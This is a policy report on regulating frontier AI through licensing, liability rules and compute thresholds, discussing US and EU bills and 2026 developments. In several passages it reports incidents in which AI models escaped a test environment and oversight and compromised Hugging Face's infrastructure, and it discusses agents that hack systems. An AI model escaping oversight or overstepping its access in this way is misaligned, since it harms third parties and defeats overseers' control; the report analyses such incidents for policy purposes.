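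Aircraft certification, which Amodei took as a template, fits better in some respects. All aircraft built to a certified design share its flaws, much as all copies of an AI model do. Manufacturers also need permission for test flights, so aviation law already covers risky activity before a product is sold. But engineers understand why wings fail far better than anyone understands why an AI model misbehaves. They learned much of this from crashes, which is a poor method for AI if the first accident could be a catastrophe. The Federal Aviation Administration also relies heavily on manufacturers' own staff to check designs. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people before regulators grounded it in 2019.

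### From the 2023 proposals to the MONITOR Act

Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed an agency that would review some algorithms before deployment. The idea became prominent on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that licensing should be part of a broader regulatory framework. In a blueprint published the same month, Microsoft called for licensing both large models and the data centres that host them.

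That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more detailed case. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but it did not represent their employers' views. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly. Ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it breaks a rule, which may be too late, whereas a licensing requirement can prevent the release.

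However, they supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

OpenAI's 2025 call for minimal extra burdens on systems of around today's capability is consistent with this condition. Its doubt that typical regulation could do much about far more capable systems is less consistent, because Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for those systems.

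Anthropic came close to the same idea in its September 2023 safety policy, which compared its approach to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale. The policy suggested that its higher risk levels might need outside audits to verify the company's tests. Guha and colleagues thought this "could easily translate into a licensing regime". *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that approval regulation deserved serious consideration, but listed groundwork that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

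As recently as September 2026, Schiff was praising a different measure, independent monitors inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act, introduced in December, would go further by giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power of approval, and it would leave stronger state laws in force.

In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited incidents that summer in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. If the coalition is right about the danger, the first half of Anderljung and colleagues' condition now looks much closer to being met. Whether the second half has been met is less clear, because the United States has barely tried binding safety standards without licences. The coalition asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits but did not mention licences.

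### Whether a regulator could judge a model

Companies and outside critics often say there is no agreed standard for a "safe" model. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points to hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods as fact. AEI argues that if developers with full access to their models cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, a government certificate of safety would give at most a false sense of security.

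This example is a weak argument against a licence aimed at catastrophic risk. The regulator would have to certify only that a model does not, for example, give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, not that it never makes mistakes. But even that is hard to establish. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Failing to find a capability also does not prove that the model lacks it.

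A regulator could partly avoid the problem by judging precautions, such as protection against theft and monitoring for misuse, which are easier to inspect than a model's abilities. It could also develop its standards in what Guha and colleagues call a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision before the full rules apply. The objection is therefore strong against a law that requires proof of "safety" next year without defining it, but weaker against a licence that covers a short list of named dangers.

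Even a good standard needs people who can apply it. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire, train and keep enough technical staff to write criteria, review applications and catch companies that operate without a licence. The FDA shows that an agency can build this kind of expertise. It had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, but it approved the first in 1995, and most of these devices perform one narrow task.

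The MONITOR Act uses outside verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes a variation in which the government licenses the verifiers, not the models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a similar idea called regulatory markets, where private bodies compete to supply oversight under government supervision. These schemes could bring in expertise faster than government hiring. But the government would still have to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

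### Cautious officials

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that officials are too cautious because of how the public assigns blame. The families of people killed by an approved drug know whom to blame, but when an agency delays a drug, most families of the people it would have saved never find out that it could have helped.

The invented costs from the earlier licensing calculation show how this could distort decisions about AI. A dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm, and holding back a safe one loses 20 units of benefit. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it is worthwhile when

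p × 1,000 < (1 − p) × 20

which means a p below about 2%. An official who expects blame for all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefit would put 2 in place of 20, and refuse any model with a p above about 0.2%. Models between 0.2% and 2% would stay off the market even though releasing them would do more good than harm.

Companies have the opposite bias. Suppose a developer collects all 20 units of benefit but would go bankrupt after paying for 100 units of harm. It would release any model with a p below about 17%. Its worst mistake, releasing a model just under that line, has an expected net loss of about 150 units, compared with about 18 for the official's worst mistake, refusing a model just over 0.2%. The official therefore does better if even a modest share of models are very risky. If nearly all of them fall between 0.2% and 2%, the official's smaller mistakes could add up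 to a larger total loss.

Excessive caution also isn't inevitable. The FDA's median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. Researchers found that some of the time saved may have come from relying on less evidence, so an agency under pressure can also approve products too readily. Even ten months would be a long wait for a frontier model, since developers now release new ones every few months.

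### The regulatory-capture argument

Licensing can protect companies that already have a licence from competitors that do not. AEI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford the cost of approval much more easily than startups can, and that economists were therefore less surprised than most when Altman asked for licensing. AEI accepts that Altman's safety concerns are genuine, but a company that sincerely fears a danger can still profit from the rule it proposes. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres would also have favoured companies that already run large ones, including Microsoft.

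Regulatory capture can also happen later, if the agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A licensing agency would be vulnerable to this because it would depend on a handful of developers for information and probably for experienced staff.

The evidence from medicine is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of licensing. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, much of which a company would have to pay for even without an approval rule. They also cite a finding that new therapeutic devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

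How much licensing burdens smaller developers depends on who needs a licence. If approval costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. A law that covers only the largest developers would spare the company making the cheaper model, but would still burden a challenger that had just grown large enough to need a licence.

When a leading developer says that licensing would entrench leading developers, it is saying that the rule would help it. That may well be true, but it is unlikely to be the company's main reason for opposing the rule. If the capture argument were right, OpenAI would also have kept asking for licences, but by 2025 it had become sceptical of conventional regulation. This is some evidence that it wasn't mainly seeking protection in 2023, though it may have realized since then that licences would delay its own releases.

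### Danger before release and after it

A model can do harm before its release. Anderljung and colleagues note that someone could steal it, that developers use models internally and test them with outside workers, and that a company might not intend to release some models widely. The OpenAI models that compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a licence that applied only to release would not have prevented the breach.

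The objection that release is the wrong checkpoint is correct, but it is a reason to regulate earlier. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a development licence that could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment, but not a full licence, and in its letter the coalition also asks for examination at that stage. A company that raises the objection should therefore say which earlier check it would accept. It might sincerely worry about earlier checks too, since researchers use many experimental versions of a model and waiting for permission each time could halt their work.

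Open-weight models strengthen the case for approval before release, because a regulator can do little afterwards. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify a copy, and revoking the licence does not remove the copies. Parameters can spread even when the developer restricts access. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

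Foreign models are a more serious problem for licensing. Guha and colleagues expect a licensing agency to have particular trouble stopping unlicensed development outside the United States. If a foreign company publishes a comparable model six months after an American regulator refuses one, the refusal has only delayed the release of such a model by six months. The delay could be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws the model can exploit, but it is much less than a ban. Guha and colleagues add that restricting access can leave fewer outsiders able to find a model's faults.

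### Political use of the power

Officials could also use a licence to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones, and secrecy makes this harder to detect. The Trump administration has not published its current framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that it is not even clear which models the framework covers.

Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal, or by leaving the decision to a court. The US Constitution also provides some protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect model algorithms or outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation, and that a licensing scheme would also have to meet the requirements of administrative law. These safeguards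 work best against an open refusal, because a company has much less to challenge if an agency keeps asking for more data and never decides.

### Which objections apply only to licensing

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on Guha and colleagues' work, says that many of the concerns about licensing also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. Transparency rules, for example, also need workable definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

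| Objection | Weaker rules it also affects | What applies to licensing alone |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed standard of "safe" | Required tests, blocking powers, reasonable care | Doubt keeps a model off the market |
| Too little expertise | Required tests, audits, blocking powers | A backlog delays releases |
| Officials are too cautious | Blocking powers, to a lesser degree | An official can refuse by not deciding |
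| Incumbents gain | Audits, registration, disclosure | Newcomers also pay for the wait |
| Release is too late | Any rule that starts at release | Nothing |
| Open-weight models cannot be recalled | Blocking or recall after release | Nothing; it favours approval first |
| Political misuse | Blocking powers | Silence works as a refusal |

Nearly everything in the last column arises because a company that needs a licence may not release its model while the regulator is undecided. Suppose a regulator has only enough staff to review 10 models a year and companies submit 15. Under a licence, the queue grows by five a year, so after two years a new applicant waits a year for its turn. If the law instead lets companies go ahead when a deadline passes, nobody waits beyond the deadline, but companies release five models a year without a review.

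A company that objects only to delay should therefore be willing to accept the same standards and tests under a blocking power. Senate negotiators were working on something like this in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which gave companies a separate reason to like it.

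Legislators could offer a similar compromise within the MONITOR Act by making approval automatic if the regulator misses a deadline. A company that rejects this offer because no one can define "safe", or because officials lack expertise, is also arguing against mandatory testing. It may be right, but it then needs to explain what binding rule it would accept for the same risk. The drawback for the public is that an understaffed regulator would approve models it had never examined. Supporters of licensing who reject the offer for that reason have a serious argument. A larger budget for the regulator would narrow the disagreement by making missed deadlines rarer.

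## The economics of strict liability and reasonable care

Under liability rules, a developer can release a model without waiting for a licence, but may have to pay damages if the model helps to cause harm. Whether that threat makes the developer more careful depends on what victims have to prove and how much the developer can pay.

### What victims would have to prove

Suppose a user designs a biological weapon with a model's help and releases the weapon in a city. The user has no money, so the victims sue the developer. Under the reasonable care standard, they must first show a breach, that is, that the developer took less care than it should have. American judges often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The victims might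 point to a missing filter on biology questions, or to an account that the developer left open after repeated warnings.

Plaintiffs must then show causation: that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. If the user could easily have got the same help from a textbook or another company's model, the missing filter made no difference. Conversation logs could settle this question, but the developer has none if the user ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

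Courts also limit liability to harm that the defendant should have foreseen. Frontier developers have warned about biological weapons so often that they would struggle to deny foreseeing them. The user's crime is a harder problem for the victims, because a deliberate crime by someone else can be a superseding cause, which ends the defendant's responsibility. A crime usually doesn't count as a superseding cause if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 1970, for example, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had known about earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline.

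Courts have been less willing to hold companies liable when their products end up in weapons. Fertilizer manufacturers were sued after bombers used fertilizer in the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995. Federal appeals courts rejected both suits, partly because of the bombers' own crimes. An AI developer would compare its model to the fertilizer. Victims of an attack that used the model could answer that a developer running a model on its own servers can watch what its customers do, unlike a fertilizer manufacturer.

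Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach, but victims must still prove causation, and a court might treat the user's crime as a superseding cause. But in a 1978 Alaska case, thieves deliberately blew up a store of explosives, and the court made the companies that were responsible for the store pay for the damage. Courts have applied strict liability to only a few activities, such as blasting, and might not extend it to AI. A legislature that wants strict liability for downstream misuse should therefore state explicitly that a user's crime does not end the developer's responsibility.

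The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told Congress that existing law will handle some AI cases well but in others may penalize the wrong people or leave victims without compensation. It added that courts may adapt slowly because they can only decide the cases in front of them.

### How the rules affect care and the amount of risk

The economic comparison of the two standards owes most to Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who set it out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). An example with invented numbers shows the main results. A model might cause a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The developer can spend $40 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3%. This lowers the expected harm from $500 million to $300 million, so the $40 million safeguard prevents $200 million in expected harm.

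If the developer could pay any amount of damages, either standard would lead it to add the safeguard. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm, so adding the safeguard cuts its expected damages by $200 million. Under reasonable care, it owes $500 million in expected damages without the safeguard and nothing with it.

The standards differ in how much risky activity they allow. Even with the safeguard, each release carries $300 million in expected harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $200 million after the cost of the safeguard and benefit nobody else. Society would be better off without the release. The developer would cancel it under strict liability but go ahead under reasonable care, because a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining harm.

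This advantage of strict liability depends on the developer receiving most of the benefits. If users and other companies gained a further $250 million that the developer could not charge for, the total benefit would be $450 million and the release would be worthwhile, but strict liability would still stop it. AI models probably create large benefits of this kind, so the effect on risky activity is an argument for strict liability only where the danger is also large.

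Reasonable care has a different weakness because it requires a court to determine which precautions were worth taking. Under strict liability, the developer works this out itself, and it usually knows more about its model than a judge does. Safeguards for AI also change quickly, so a court deciding a case years later may struggle to reconstruct what a careful developer would have done.

### When the developer cannot pay

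In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed what happens when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. If the developer in the example has assets of $10 billion, it can lose at most $10 billion, even if the catastrophe costs $100 billion.

Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is then 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, without the safeguard and $30 million with it. The safeguard costs $40 million and saves the developer only $20 million, so the developer skips it. Under a well-set standard of reasonable care, skipping the safeguard still costs $50 million in expected liability, but adding it reduces that to zero, so the developer spends the $40 million.

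Under strict liability, adding this safeguard would be worth the cost to the developer only if it had assets above $20 billion, compared with $8 billion under reasonable care. Some frontier developers belong to companies worth far more than either figure. However, the damages from a catastrophe that killed a million people would exceed any company's assets, and an AI developer's value might collapse just when victims tried to collect.

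The result in favour of reasonable care also depends on what the developer expects courts to do. If it thinks there is only a 70% chance that a court would recognize the missing safeguard as a breach, its expected liability falls to $35 million and it skips the safeguard. It would also ignore a requirement to spend $60 million, even if the spending were worthwhile for society, because its expected liability is at most $50 million.

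Causation is a more serious difficulty, which the legal scholar Marcel Kahan analysed in 1989. Without the safeguard, the chance of catastrophe is 5 in 1,000, and 3 of those 5 catastrophes would have happened anyway. There is therefore a 40% chance that the safeguard would have prevented any particular one. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so the developer owes nothing if the victims have no other evidence. If the victims can use logs to prove exactly which catastrophes the safeguard would have stopped, the developer's expected liability is 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million. Adding the safeguard would save the developer that amount, as it would under strict liability, and the developer skips the safeguard in either case.

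The $50 million figure therefore assumes that a careless developer pays for every catastrophe, including those the safeguard would not have prevented. A legislature could write that rule into a statute. It could also allow enforcement before any harm occurs, as California's SB 1047 originally would have. If inspectors would discover the missing safeguard one time in four, a fine of just over $160 million would make adding the safeguard cheaper than risking the fine, and a company with $10 billion could pay it. For very large harms, penalties for poor precautions are more promising than damages under either standard, if an agency can tell which precautions matter.

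### Insurance and damages for near misses

One of the two main replies that supporters of strict liability make to the judgment-proof problem is to require developers to buy insurance. If the law required $25 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay $125 million in claims without the safeguard and $75 million with it. If the premium reflected this difference, the developer would save $50 million by adding the safeguard, enough to justify it. But the insurer would have to check that the safeguard was in place and know how well it worked. If it charged every developer the same premium, a developer would gain nothing from being careful.

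Insurers might also refuse to sell that much cover. In the United States, each nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance, and a pool funded by all the reactor operators raises the total available for an accident to about $16 billion. This is less than the $20 billion the example requires, and the law that created the pool also limits the operators' liability.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the other reply in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating the Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect full damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes that courts make companies pay part of them earlier, through punitive damages for near misses, where a model did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The breach of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 might qualify if a court thought the same failure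 could have ended much worse.

In the example, the developer could not pay $90 billion of the harm, so the uncollectable part has an expected cost of $450 million without the safeguard. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe. The chance of a near miss is then 10% without the safeguard and 6% with it. Punitive damages of $4.5 billion for each near miss would cost the developer an expected $450 million without the safeguard and $270 million with it. Adding the safeguard would therefore save the developer an expected $180 million in punitive damages and $20 million in liability for the catastrophe itself. The total, $200 million, equals society's gain from the safeguard.

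The calculation works only if near misses come before catastrophes, somebody notices them, and a court can estimate how likely they were to become worse. American law would also have to change. Most states allow punitive damages only for something like malice or recklessness, a condition that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. So a near miss that caused $50 million of damage would normally support less than $500 million in punitive damages, not $4.5 billion.

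| Rule in the illustrative example | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it, including the $40 million | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, unlimited assets | $500 million | $340 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $10 billion in assets | $50 million | $70 million | No |
| Reasonable care, well set, $10 billion in assets | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
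| Reasonable care, victims must prove the safeguard would have helped | $20 million at most | $40 million | No |
| Strict liability with $25 billion of accurately priced insurance | $125 million | $115 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with near-miss damages | $500 million | $340 million | Yes |

### Whether the companies' objections hold

Developers choose a model's filters, access checks and monitoring, and whether to publish its parameters. They and their allies say that downstream misuse is outside their control, but these choices give developers some influence over it, even though they don't control a criminal's intentions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that warns about extreme risks from AI, relies on this point in a model bill for state legislatures, which would treat frontier developers as manufacturers because they can test and safeguard the underlying model.

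The objection is stronger against strict liability, because a developer would also pay for misuse that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped. The same model bill would allow joint and several liability, under which victims can collect all their damages from any one responsible party. Since criminals rarely have money, the developer could end up paying nearly all the damages. A company can reasonably call that unfair, but it should then accept liability for failing to take reasonable care, which covers only the safeguards it controls. It should also find it easier to accept liability for harm that its own AI agents do without a criminal user.

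The claim that such exposure is uninsurable is probably right for the largest catastrophes. Insurers prefer many small, unrelated losses with a long record, whereas all copies of an AI model share the same flaws and could fail together. But the risk remains even if no insurer will take it, and without liability the public bears it. A developer whose only worry is insurance could propose compulsory cover up to the most insurers will sell, perhaps with an industry pool for losses above that. A cap on damages would make insurance easier to buy but weaken developers' incentives to take care.

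Strict liability could well end the open release of the most capable models. Their developers would remain liable for copies they could not monitor or switch off, while earning little from most users. This would be a loss if the models were fairly safe. Suppose that publishing a model earns its developer $10 million, gives everyone else $400 million in benefits and causes $100 million in expected harm. Strict liability would stop the release, even though it would leave society $310 million better off. If the expected harm were $500 million, stopping the release would be right. This concern therefore supports limiting strict liability to models with dangerous capabilities, but not exempting open release altogether.

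The Future of Life Institute's bill excludes cases where someone else has substantially altered the model, in order to protect developers. But people who want to misuse an open-weight model can often retrain it cheaply to remove its safeguards. If that counts as a substantial alteration, the developer escapes liability for the most obvious kind of misuse, and if it doesn't, the exclusion gives open developers little protection.

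Another objection is that liability would lead companies to hide evidence of risk. Victims' lawyers can demand internal test results, and a document showing that the developer knew about a danger could seriously weaken its defense. This problem is worse under reasonable care, where knowledge of the danger helps prove a breach. Under strict liability the developer owes the same ordinary damages whether or not it knew, so it has more reason to look for dangers and fix them. It might still avoid sharing what it found, because outsiders could use the results to prove causation or seek punitive damages. Weil's proposal could increase this secrecy, since a company that disclosed a near miss might owe billions.

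Legislators can reduce the problem without giving up liability. They can require tests and incident reports, so that staying ignorant is a violation. They can also restrict the use of some reports in court, as American law does with the findings of federal air accident investigators. A company that sincerely raises the objection should welcome these measures.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also published a model bill on strict liability, which it says would make developers improve safety before release. The bill would let victims and state attorneys general sue, and would void any contract that made someone else cover a frontier developer's losses. Without that clause, a developer could shift the cost to smaller business customers with even less money. The developer's own assets would still be limited, so strict liability would need insurance or something like it to deal with catastrophes.

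### The federal proposals

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause covers models' unintended actions against third parties. It fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems much better than it fits the biological weapon case, in which the model does what the user asks and the user then attacks the victims. A court might still apply the clause to the weapon case if it read "unintended" as unintended by the developer, but legislators who want to cover downstream misuse would need to say so.

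The clause is therefore a useful test of the companies' main objection. A company that opposes paying for its users' crimes has much less reason to oppose paying when its own agent acts without instructions. It could still dispute who should pay when one company develops a model and another runs it.

The draft relies on more than damages. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Such penalties can influence a company even if it could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

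Other members of Congress have also focused on agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack into systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Days later, Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

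The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is broader. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability to AI systems and allow suits over defective design and failure to warn. In defective design cases, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative. That is close to asking whether it took reasonable care, although lawyers often describe product liability as strict.

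The Senate's duty-of-care draft, negotiated by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would instead require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. It would also let developers challenge in federal court a decision to block a model, according to Stan. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

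With that power, the government could enforce reasonable care before anyone was hurt. Nobody would need to prove that a missing safeguard caused a particular catastrophe, and the developer's limited assets would matter much less. The Commerce Department would still have to know which precautions were reasonable, and the senators disagreed over who should run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear what the penalty for a violation would be or whether victims could sue. If the draft's preemption of state AI laws had extended to lawsuits under state law, it could have reduced developers' liability overall.

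A separate draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Trump America AI Act, also contains a duty of care. The duty would cover foreseeable harm in general and apply to companies that deploy AI as well as to developers, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. A company's view of one draft is therefore weak evidence of its view of the other.

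The European Union has moved more slowly. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that incidents with AI agents have since led to new calls for legislation. Part of the debate concerns who should pay for harm a model causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Illinois SB 3444

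Illinois bill SB 3444 would have reduced liability for catastrophes. OpenAI told reporters that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said that the company opposed protection "against all liability" (Munis, 2026).

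That description goes a little too far. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it had not published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

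The protection would still have been very broad, extending to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because intent involving AI would be hard to prove. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil is not neutral, having helped lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island with bills that would increase developers' liability, but the economics supports this view. In the example, a developer that published its protocol and carelessly skipped the safeguard would owe nothing. Victims might be able to prove recklessness if the developer had calculated that spending $40 million would prevent $200 million of expected harm and had still refused to spend it. The bill would therefore have given developers a reason not to make the calculation.

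OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it objects to more than strict liability, since the bill would have protected developers that failed to take even reasonable care. The publication requirements would also have added little to OpenAI's obligations, because California's SB 53 already required it to publish a safety framework. OpenAI may still accept some binding rules, as it told Munis that it had worked with legislators in California and New York on laws that include penalties.

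Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is also weaker evidence than it may appear. The company backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and incident reports and would make developers liable for certain harms to children. Munis describes that bill as creating no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic was defending existing negligence law, and a company can do that while opposing strict liability. The Illinois Senate never voted on SB 3444. After several extensions of the committee deadline, it sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

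## Measurements that bear on fixed compute thresholds

A licensing or liability rule has to define which developers it covers, and most frontier AI laws do this by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some developers and outside researchers object that a fixed threshold is a poor guide to danger and soon goes out of date. One way to check this objection is to measure how quickly training becomes more efficient.

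### How developers count training compute

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) on each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second uses the hardware and the training time. If 25,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

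A law also has to specify which operations count toward its threshold. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It does not list the experiments a company runs beforehand to work out how to train the model.

Lawmakers like compute because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while test results come later. Compute also tracks cost. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations on the hardware above would cost about $140 million, which few small firms could afford. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that compute can be detected and withheld, and that only a few companies supply the chips.

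### The thresholds in the main laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also change the threshold or designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its most demanding duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The federal draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 also used 10²⁶. California's vetoed SB 1047 had combined a compute threshold with a training-cost threshold.

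### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

The best available measurement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within months, so models from different years may have no informative test in common. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

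score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together places every model on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after t years. This is a faster decline than in earlier estimates, including one in which the required compute halved about every eight months.

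| Years later | Operations needed if compute falls sixfold a year | Operations needed if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months, compared with 27 months at the slower rate. By December 2026, a developer could probably use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that needed 10²⁶ when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

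There are reasons not to rely heavily on the exact figures. The scale reduces capability to a single number, but Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one. A model that specializes in biology or hacking could become dangerous with less compute than its general score suggests. Many training improvements also work better in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small developers may therefore gain less than the table implies, and its bottom row is the least reliable.

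Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, so the study is not fully independent of the companies. The other three work at Epoch AI, a research organization. The team published its code.

The table also does not show whether a threshold would miss the most capable models. If leading developers use more compute each year, their newest models will stay above the threshold and only their followers' models will fall below it. That gap might be tolerable, because society would have had a year or two to prepare for what the followers' models can do.

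### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The gap now appears to extend to Anthropic's frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so the low figures are not the result of leaving out the later stages of training.

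This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. The law treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded that threshold. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally have released most of its 2026 models without one. A company that kept all its models just below the threshold would have no obligations under the law, whatever its revenue.

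California's SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed this to relying on the compute threshold alone, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The threshold was probably not the only gap. SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a lower threshold might not have been enough to cover the breach.

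The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. Developers can measure it easily, but they usually keep the figures secret, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that an early Opus 4 model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lowered the estimate after reading Anthropic's statement. A regulator without access to company records could also overestimate a model's compute.

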